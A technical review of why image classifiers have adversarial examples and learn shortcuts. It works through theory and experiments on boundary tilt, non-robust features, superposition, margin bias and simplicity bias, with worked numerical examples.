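A network's weights can have components in directions where its training data have none, because training does not remove those components. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof assumes that all the data lie in a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of each weight vector that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value.

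These leftover weights make the output steep in directions perpendicular to the data. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number that the data do not use, m the number of neurons and k the number active for a given input. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the neurons are active and the data leave 90% of the dimensions unused, this is 0.47. The bound doesn't depend on the labels or on how long training lasts.

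Melamed and colleagues separately prove that a short step reaches the boundary, because a steep gradient at one point does not guarantee it. They construct a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, and show that moving any data point some distance along it changes the point's class. That distance is at most proportional to the network's output at the point if the unused dimensions are a fixed share of all input dimensions and the helpful active neurons are a fixed share of all neurons. But the proof requires the data to leave far more dimensions unused than there are neurons. For 100 neurons and 100,000 input dimensions, more than 65,000 dimensions would have to be unused. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof.

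The theory predicts that smaller starting weights, or a penalty that shrinks weights during training, will move the boundary farther from the data in the unused directions. Melamed and colleagues tested the first prediction on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary outside the data subspace but had almost no effect on the distance within it.

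Real images only roughly fit the assumption of a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data manifolds as an open problem.

### A boundary that follows the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a curved version of this picture. They trained a small network on red and blue clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between clusters. In this model, a short vertical step across the boundary produces an adversarial example without bringing the image any closer to real examples of the other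 class.

They describe a fast clinging phase of training, in which the boundary moves close to the sheet, followed by a slower dimpling phase, in which it bends to the correct side of each cluster. They argue that a steep vertical gradient makes training easier because the boundary then needs to bend only slightly. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. That fits the two phases but does not show the shape of the boundary.

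To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They compared the distance an attack had to move an image along the manifold with the distance it needed when it could move the image in any direction. The last column gives the ratio of these distances expected for a flat, randomly oriented boundary, using the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues.

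| Dataset | Input dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Distance along the manifold ÷ unrestricted distance | Ratio for a random orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks that could move only off the manifold travelled at most 3% further than unrestricted ones. The shortest steps therefore lead almost entirely off the manifold, as the model predicts, but a random direction would too, because the manifold occupies so few of the dimensions. Only the CIFAR-10 ratio is higher than a random orientation would give. These distances are weak evidence that training favours off-manifold directions, because they would also fit a boundary that training had failed to turn towards the data.

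Shamir and colleagues also split ordinary adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the logit margin on the three datasets, mostly because it was much shorter than the perpendicular part. For a step along the gradient of a linear function, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, which for the part along the manifold would be about 7%, 3% and 3%.

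### What adversarial training does to the tilt

If tilt causes adversarial examples, training against them should reduce the tilt. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training works this way. They tested this directly only on two-dimensional data from two bell-shaped distributions. An ordinary network's boundary tilted along the direction of low variance, and adversarial training removed the tilt, more completely when the attacks were stronger. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to an approximate data manifold than those for ordinary networks. An untilted boundary would have this effect, but they did not measure the boundary's angle on real images.

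When the boundary is less tilted, its normal should also be a better guide to what a network uses. Kim, Seo and Jeon ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the gradient of the training loss, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with a constant and trained new networks on the altered images. Accuracy generally fell more when the rankings came from networks trained against stronger attacks, which shows that those networks' gradients pointed to more informative pixels. But the test measured the accuracy of the new networks, so it cannot establish which pixels the original networks relied on.

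In the dimpled manifold model, by contrast, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, so Shamir and colleagues expect the boundary to make sharper turns. Paiton and colleagues' 2026 measurements on CIFAR-10 are evidence against that prediction, because they found a flatter boundary after adversarial training. The results do not rule out the whole model, since in ordinary networks the boundary near an image curved away from it on average, as a dimple would. They also do not confirm the tilt conjecture, because a flat boundary can have any tilt.

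Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a rival explanation based on the size of class regions. They define a class's region as all possible inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%, then estimate how many directions the samples vary in. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while the natural images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. They argue that a region this large passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

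Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, and random images were farther from those regions. This is broader evidence on deep networks than the tilt account has, but the dimension and distance measurements are not independent. If a short step from a random image makes the network confident, the resulting sample is still nearly pure noise, and noise varies in every direction, so a short distance tends to produce a high dimension.

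A large region also isn't enough to cause adversarial examples, because the boundary's position and angle relative to the data matter too. In the half-noise problem, each class region of the linear classifier extends in all 10,000 directions, yet a black-sided image has to turn visibly grey before it reaches the other class. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the boundary's angle, and Paiton and colleagues left the link between curvature and overfitting to future work.

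### Adversarial examples among realistic images

Tilt cannot explain every adversarial example. For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Because they controlled every setting, they knew the data manifold exactly. When they attacked a network in the usual way, the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example was almost always the original image. The attacks had therefore moved the images off the manifold almost at right angles to it, as both the tilt account and the dimpled manifold model predict.

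Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold by changing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. They kept the letter and font fixed, so the correct answer stayed the same. Adversarial examples of this kind existed, but they were harder to find and usually changed the pixels more. For handwritten characters and clothing, where the true manifold is unknown, the researchers used generative models trained separately on each class. Some of the changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. A few images looked irregular and probably lay slightly off the true manifold.

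Stutz and colleagues conclude that these on-manifold examples are generalisation errors found by search rather than by chance. Training on them improved accuracy on normal test images. More training data also reduced on-manifold errors, but gave little protection against ordinary attacks, so the two weaknesses seem to have different causes. A tilt along a direction of low variance changes few labels on natural data, so it can explain the ordinary attacks but not the on-manifold errors.

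On-manifold examples are also better evidence of what a classifier relies on, because the changes stay within the range found in real data. If removing a collar makes a classifier stop recognising a pullover, the classifier relied on the collar or something that changed with it, at least for that image. Identifying the concept is harder, since one change to a generator's settings can alter several properties at once.

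A change to an image can look meaningful without affecting the classifier's decision. In one attack that changed a network's classification from plane to ship, Shamir and colleagues found that the part of the change along the manifold turned the grass blue, like the sea. Adding that part alone barely changed the logits, so the blue grass isn't evidence that the network used the background to tell planes from ships.

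## Whether adversarial perturbations reveal features the classifier uses

If adversarial perturbations work only because the decision boundary is tilted, they move images in a direction that has little to do with how the classifier sorts natural images. A competing explanation is that they change a feature the classifier uses, one that predicts the class in natural images but is so faint that a small perturbation can reverse it.

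### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model of such a property. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability, say, 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

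Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is only 6% of a standard deviation, but the average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y, and the classifier is right 0.13% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

More data would not solve this problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with an error rate of δ on normal data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. For a classifier that is 99% accurate on normal data, that is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers accuracy on normal data by about five points.

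The averaging classifier relies on the weak features jointly, but hardly at all on any one of them. Changing a single weak feature flips the classification of a typical input only after a step of 300 standard deviations. Changing all of them equally flips it after a step of Euclidean length 3. Real data have a standard deviation of about 3.2 in that direction, because the two classes lie on opposite sides, so the boundary is about 0.95 standard deviations away, compared with 158 for the direction z in the tilted example. The boundary is also barely tilted, since its normal is only 17° from the line between the class averages.

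### Training on the perturbations alone

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) examines whether photographs contain features like these. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust otherwise. In the example above, the attack lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.84 for the strong feature, which is robust, and from 0.03 to −0.03 for a weak feature, which is non-robust.

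They tested for useful non-robust features by building a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the image's true class.
2. Change the image slightly, until an ordinary trained network assigns it to the target class. To a person it looks almost the same.
3. Label the changed image with the target class.
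4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with a fixed rule is more surprising. If the rule relabeled every cat as "dog", for example, a network could fit the training set by learning to call cat shapes "dog", and would then misclassify real cats. The new networks learned enough from the perturbations to overcome this.

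The rule also addresses the objection that, in the random version, the perturbations might add faint traces of the target's visible features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a response to the study and found that it could produce a small amount of test accuracy. With the fixed rule, the visible features of each image point to the wrong class.

These results imply that at least some of the perturbations contain features that predict the class in real photographs. If the boundary were tilted along a direction that carries no information about the class, the perturbations would all lie along that direction, and the new network would learn to use it. Its accuracy on natural images would then be no better than chance, about 10%.

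This does not prove that the original network relies on those features. The new networks used them because the training set contained no better ones. The original network could use the whole image, and its predictions on natural photographs may depend on the fragile features heavily or only a little.

### Perturbations that carry no feature

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He changed the attack so that it fooled one network while other networks, trained the same way, still predicted the original class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary perturbed images gave 62.0% test accuracy when the target classes were random and 33.4% when a fixed rule chose them. With Nakkiran's attack, the results were 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance.

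Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks use these features by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points. For each adversarial example, they calculated how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output, and divided that by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the class had really changed, while a score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

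The mix depended on the strength of the attack. When each pixel could change by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. The weakest perturbations, which come closest to the shortest step to the boundary, are therefore the least reliable guide to the features a network uses.

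The two kinds also respond differently to image transformations and training methods. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes left 95% of ordinary adversarial examples in their target class, but returned 86% of those made with Nakkiran's attack to their original class. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of low scores at 3 levels from 39.6% to 16.2%. It left the average length of the step needed to manipulate the shared features at 0.38, whereas adversarial training increased that length to 1.61.

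This assumes that the copies use the same features. If one network had learned a genuine feature that the others had missed, an attack on it would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also note that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

It is also unclear whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification, the setting in which Ilyas and colleagues found them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines this by comparing robust and non-robust features across different learning paradigms. The answer matters if "feature" means a general property of images, but much less if the question is what a classifier relies on. A classifier can depend on a source tag that marks horses in one collection of photographs, even if the tag is useless for almost any other task.

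Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of training set. Its images had last-layer features in an adversarially trained network that matched those of chosen training images, so that mainly robust features would predict the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust network. In the 2026 replication, its accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3 levels, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network, but only 2.0% at 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8 levels changed features that the copies shared. The new network apparently learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them, so which features a network learns depends on the training method as well as the data.

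### Why training can prefer fragile features

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no robust classifier is as accurate as the fragile one. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study data for which an accurate and robust network exists, and prove that training still leads to a fragile one.

The proof builds on a theorem from *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) and later work. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, as in a two-layer ReLU network. It also assumes a logistic or exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let N(x) be the network's output and θ the list of all its weights and biases. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of θ approaches a stationary point of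 this problem:

minimise ½||θ||², subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Training tends towards small weights that still give every example a logit margin of at least 1. In a linear classifier without a bias, this is the same as pushing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, because an example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by ||w||. But in a network, the smallest weights that meet the margin can leave the boundary close to the examples.

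An invented example shows why. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and the data are 100 points, 50 in each class. Each point is 100 units from the origin and at right angles to all the others. One network has two neurons, each with weights pointing towards the sum of one class's points. Another has one neuron for each point, with a negative bias that keeps it off at the other 99.

| | Two shared neurons | One neuron per point |
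|---|---|---|
| Logit margin at every point | 1 | 1 |
| ½\|\|θ\|\|² | 0.14 | 100 |
| Distance to the boundary | 10 | 71 |

The second network puts the boundary halfway between points of opposite classes, as far as possible from both. But the biases that isolate its neurons are large, so the objective strongly favours the first network. In the first network, the shortest step across the boundary changes the input by only 1 unit along each of the 100 directions. These changes add up in the shared neurons, much as the small shifts did across the 10,000 weak features.

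Training may stop at a stationary point that is not the minimum, so the proofs cover every stationary point. Vardi and colleagues assume m training examples of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other, with a fixed share in each class. The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest dot product between two examples. A robust network exists whose decision boundary lies at a distance proportional to √d from the examples. But in every network that training can approach, a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m) changes the predicted class of every training example when it is added or subtracted according to the example's class.

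*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to test data and larger training sets. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and the training set must contain at least k(ln d)² examples. The trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, yet a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) flips almost all of these classifications. Using a wider network or different starting weights does not prevent this, whereas the weakness that Melamed and colleagues found came from the starting weights.

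The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. An input's position along this direction predicts its class almost perfectly, so the direction is a useful but non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. When both classes have the same number of clusters, the direction is parallel to the line between the class averages, so tilt is not the cause.

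These theorems give reason to expect fragile features even where sturdier ones are available, but they don't describe the networks in the experiments above. They cover two-layer networks, leave the constants unspecified and assume near-perpendicular data, whereas photographs of the same class are usually similar. That last assumption may matter less than the proofs suggest. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on datasets with far more examples than input dimensions, which the theorem does not allow, and the same perturbation still flipped almost every example.

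### Features that share directions

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with n coordinates has room for only n perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The sum is called interference. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05 or −0.05. If a natural image activates ten of them with strength 1, the contributions partly cancel and typically come to about 0.16. An attacker who changes all 1,000 by only 0.02, each with the sign that helps, adds 1.

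Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that squeeze many classes through a narrow layer. The input listed the evidence for each class, and the correct label was the class with the most, so the researchers could calculate the correct label after any perturbation. The attacks they found closely matched the best perturbation predicted from the network's weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random perturbations.

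High similarity alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the prediction is the boundary normal carried back to the input, which is the best direction of attack in any linear network. A more specific finding is that an attack on the boundary between classes j and k also changes the evidence for a third class i, in proportion to |wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ)|, where w is a class's weight vector. If the weight vectors did not overlap, evidence for the third class would not affect the margin. The success rate of attacks transferred between networks also rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

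The evidence from realistic networks is more limited. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the tests on image classifiers correlate attacks with overlaps in the classifier head and do not examine features recovered from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, while adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in the image classifier ResNet18, so there they tested only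 whether adversarial training reduced it. They measured superposition by how badly a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the network's activations. Reconstruction was better for the adversarially trained versions, a sign of less superposition by this measure. But activations that vary in fewer directions could also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much.

On this account, a perturbation may act on features that the network encodes but hardly uses for the decision being studied. Evidence for "frog" could move the margin between "plane" and "ship" because the directions happen to overlap. Such small overlaps can matter under attack, when thousands of them add up, but have almost no effect on natural photographs of planes and ships.

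### How much the size of a class region explains

The dimension theory that Salvatore and colleagues published in March 2026 does not depend on particular features. Besides the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, they measured a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The inputs the network confidently assigned to a class varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, while natural images of a class varied in about 20.

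To connect dimension with distance, they model a class region as a randomly placed ellipsoid that extends in d of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to this region is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each missing dimension adds about 1/6. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and a radius matched to a real network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. A root of 50 is about 7, which is still far longer than a typical adversarial step, so the model captures the trend better than the actual distances.

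Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot fully explain adversarial perturbations, because robust networks shrink their class regions as a whole rather than just ignoring certain features. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues are consistent with other classes being close to an image in many directions. They followed 50 perpendicular directions from each image, and in the ordinary network people could notice the perturbations only beyond the 50th.

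Dimension is a poor guide to the concepts a classifier uses, though, because it can be about the same for a meaningful phrase and for gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The region for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as the region for a string of random letters.

### Scrambling a direction on natural images

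The feature account and the tilt account make different predictions about natural images that nobody has attacked. Take a suspect direction v of length 1 and leave the network unchanged. For each test image x, replace its component along v with that of another test image x′, chosen at random:

x − (v·x)v + (v·x′)v.

Each scrambled component still occurs in a real image, but it no longer predicts the label. Accuracy should fall if the classifier relies on that component, and barely change if the boundary is merely tilted along v.

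The tilted example from the previous section had a boundary at 81° and a direction z that varied by only 0.001 and did not predict the label. Scrambling z would change about 0.3% of the predictions but not the expected accuracy.

Now suppose z does predict the label. Its mean is 0.003 in one class and −0.003 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001 within each class. The other direction, u, has means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of u + 3,000z and is right 99.9% of the time. Its boundary is tilted by almost 90° and lies about 0.003 from each class average, so judged by angle and distance it looks like an extreme case of tilting. But scrambling z would lower its accuracy to about 50%. The scrambling test can therefore distinguish a faint but informative direction from a useless one, which the angle of the boundary cannot do.

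A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than no change. If the classifier pools many weak features, scrambling one of them barely changes accuracy. In the example with 10,000 features, replacing 5,000 of them with values drawn separately from random inputs would still leave an accuracy of 93%. Replacing all 10,000 with the values from one other input would lower it to 50%. The test could also miss a direction that matters only through superposition, because interference is small on natural images. In a deep network, the shortest step differs from image to image, so the test would have to scramble a set of directions shared by many perturbations. It would also need a control that scrambles the same number of other directions with the same natural variation.

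The low-pass experiment of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues is close to this test, because they removed the high frequencies from test images without changing the trained networks. But they deleted a component instead of exchanging it between images. They also chose the directions by frequency, and adversarial perturbations need not lie in the high-frequency band. Networks trained from scratch on low-pass images lost far less accuracy, so retraining the networks before testing would have hidden most of the dependence.

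Unlike the scrambling test, Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled datasets use the adversarial perturbations themselves. With these datasets, they showed that the perturbations predict the class in natural images. But their method measures what a new network can learn from the perturbations, while the scrambling test measures how many of the original network's correct answers depend on them.

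## Why training places the boundary along a shortcut

Training can place a classifier's boundary along a shortcut even when the data contain an intended feature, usually called the core feature, that predicts every training label. This happens partly because training tends towards small weights, as described in the previous section. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every example a logit margin of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For a small dataset, we can work out this maximum-margin boundary by hand.

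### The widest margin uses both features

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the core feature equals y, and the shortcut equals 3y. Every example x is then either (1, 3) or (−1, −3). The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and an example's logit margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right.

| Features used | Smallest weights with logit margin 1 | Squared length of weights | Boundary distance |
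|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut only | (0, 0.33) | 0.11 | 3 |
| Both | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | 3.16 |

All three classifiers are 100% accurate on these data. The boundary with normal (1, 3), which is parallel to the line between the classes, has the widest margin, and the shortcut supplies 0.9 of each logit margin of 1. An exception with label 1 at (1, −3), such as a water bird photographed on land, scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier gets it wrong. Both feature values are common in the data, so the error comes from reliance on the shortcut, not from extreme inputs.

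The shortcut dominates because it varies three times as much as the core feature. If both had size 1, the normal would be (1, 1) and the exception would lie on the boundary.

### One exception, and the cost of memorising it

Adding the exception to the training data changes the result completely. The weights must now satisfy

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are (1, 0) and the shortcut gets no weight. One exception among a million examples is enough to have this effect, because the conditions don't depend on how many examples impose them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a similar example and points out that it creates a puzzle, because real datasets usually contain exceptions and classifiers trained on them use shortcuts anyway.

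One answer is that real inputs also contain details that single out individual examples, such as the grain of one photograph. Give the exception a third feature, with value 10, that is zero for every other example. Its condition becomes

w₁ − 3w₂ + 10w₃ ≥ 1.

Weights of about (0.1, 0.3, 0.18) satisfy both conditions with a squared length of 0.13, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. The classifier again uses the shortcut for the ordinary examples, and it memorises the exception through its noise. A new exception doesn't have that noise, so its score is again −0.8, even though training accuracy is 100%.

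Each further exception increases the penalty for relying on the shortcut. With k exceptions, each with its own noise feature of size 10, the best shortcut weight is s = 3/(10 + 0.36k), and a new exception scores 1 − 6s. That score stays negative until the training data contain 23 exceptions, however many ordinary examples there are.

### When the core feature is harder to fit

In real data, the core feature is rarely a single number that equals the label. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits without any shortcut, and found that the classifiers needed larger weights as the number of training examples grew. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Fitting only the few exceptions to the shortcut with core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting every example with them, so a classifier can keep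 its weights small by using the shortcut for the ordinary examples.

Let r be the length of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. For a shortcut of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w_s in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the logit margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies any example whose margin was 1. If r is close to 1, the upper limit is close to zero, so the classifier barely uses the shortcut.

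*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a noisy core feature alongside many noise features. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise the examples where noise makes that feature point to the wrong class, which are a fixed share of all the examples. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails, so its weights are smaller if those examples are rare enough.

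They tested this with worst-group accuracy, a standard measure of shortcut use. Researchers divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and report the lowest group accuracy. One dataset was CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Making the network wider improved average accuracy but raised the error on the worst group from 25.6% to over 60%.

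This happened even though Sagawa and colleagues gave the small groups extra weight in the training loss. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, reweighting the examples doesn't change its maximum-margin boundary. Deleting examples until all groups were the same size worked much better. A wide network trained on the remaining 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. When the core feature is noisy, each deletion may remove an example that a classifier using that feature would have had to memorise.

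### Making the margins equal

A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature has no noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features: a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. A linear classifier reached 100% accuracy on these examples but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so having too many parameters was not the cause.

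The random noise features made exceptions easy to memorise. If the classifier uses an exception's own 298 noise values, multiplied by its label, as weights, that exception's logit margin rises by about 298 units, while any other example's margin typically moves by only about 17, up or down.

Puli and colleagues propose training a classifier to give all examples equal logit margins instead of maximizing the margin. A maximum-margin classifier can give ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. The researchers prove that when there are more examples than features, the only linear classifiers that give every example in their model the same margin use the core feature alone.

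The three-feature example shows why the number of examples matters. The smallest weights give every example a margin of exactly 1, so requiring equal margins does not rule out the shortcut. But suppose the ordinary examples have a little noise in the third feature, either 1 or −1. The smallest weights become about (0.18, 0.34, 0.18), and the ordinary margins range from 1 to 1.37. These margins are equal only if the third feature's weight is zero, and the exception's margin can then match them only if the shortcut's weight is also zero.

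The usual loss keeps falling as a margin grows. Puli and colleagues designed or adapted four losses that start rising again beyond some margin. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to the squared score. The table compares this penalty with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting the label "toxic". "Tuned with groups" means the researchers chose training settings using validation data with group labels.

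| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned with groups | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned with groups | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Squared-score penalty, tuned with groups | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, tuned without groups | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned without groups | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Squared-score penalty, tuned without groups | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

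Without group labels, which are often unavailable, the penalty still beat ordinary training by 7 to 13 points, while Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. But each figure averages only two runs, and the first CelebA result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. These networks also have more weights than examples, so the theorem does not cover them. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed the result of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both limit the margins in a similar way.

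### Simple features come first

Shortcuts also have an advantage at the start of training, long before the boundary approaches the maximum-margin one. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the first step of gradient descent moves the weights towards the average of yx. In the two-feature example with 1% exceptions, this average is (1, 2.94), so the shortcut gets almost three times the weight of the core feature. Later steps correct this, but the shortcut's relative weight falls only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

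To isolate this effect, they copied the ordinary examples in a balanced dataset until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the shortcut.

Features also differ in how complicated a boundary they need. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which one feature could separate the classes with a single cut, while each of the others needed four. Any one feature was enough for perfect accuracy. They then scrambled features between examples, much like the test at the end of the previous section. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on the networks' predictions, but scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened with 249 complex features and one simple one.

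Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained on these data reached about 95% test accuracy, and scrambling the simple feature lowered their accuracy to 50%. With the simple feature removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

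Using every feature would have put the boundary much farther from the examples, so these networks did not find the widest margin in input space. This does not contradict the theorem about small weights, because a network can have small weights and still have a boundary close to the examples. Besides simplicity, the size of a feature's values influences whether a network uses it. In the experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues with an alternating pattern, the network ignored the simpler feature when that feature's values were small enough.

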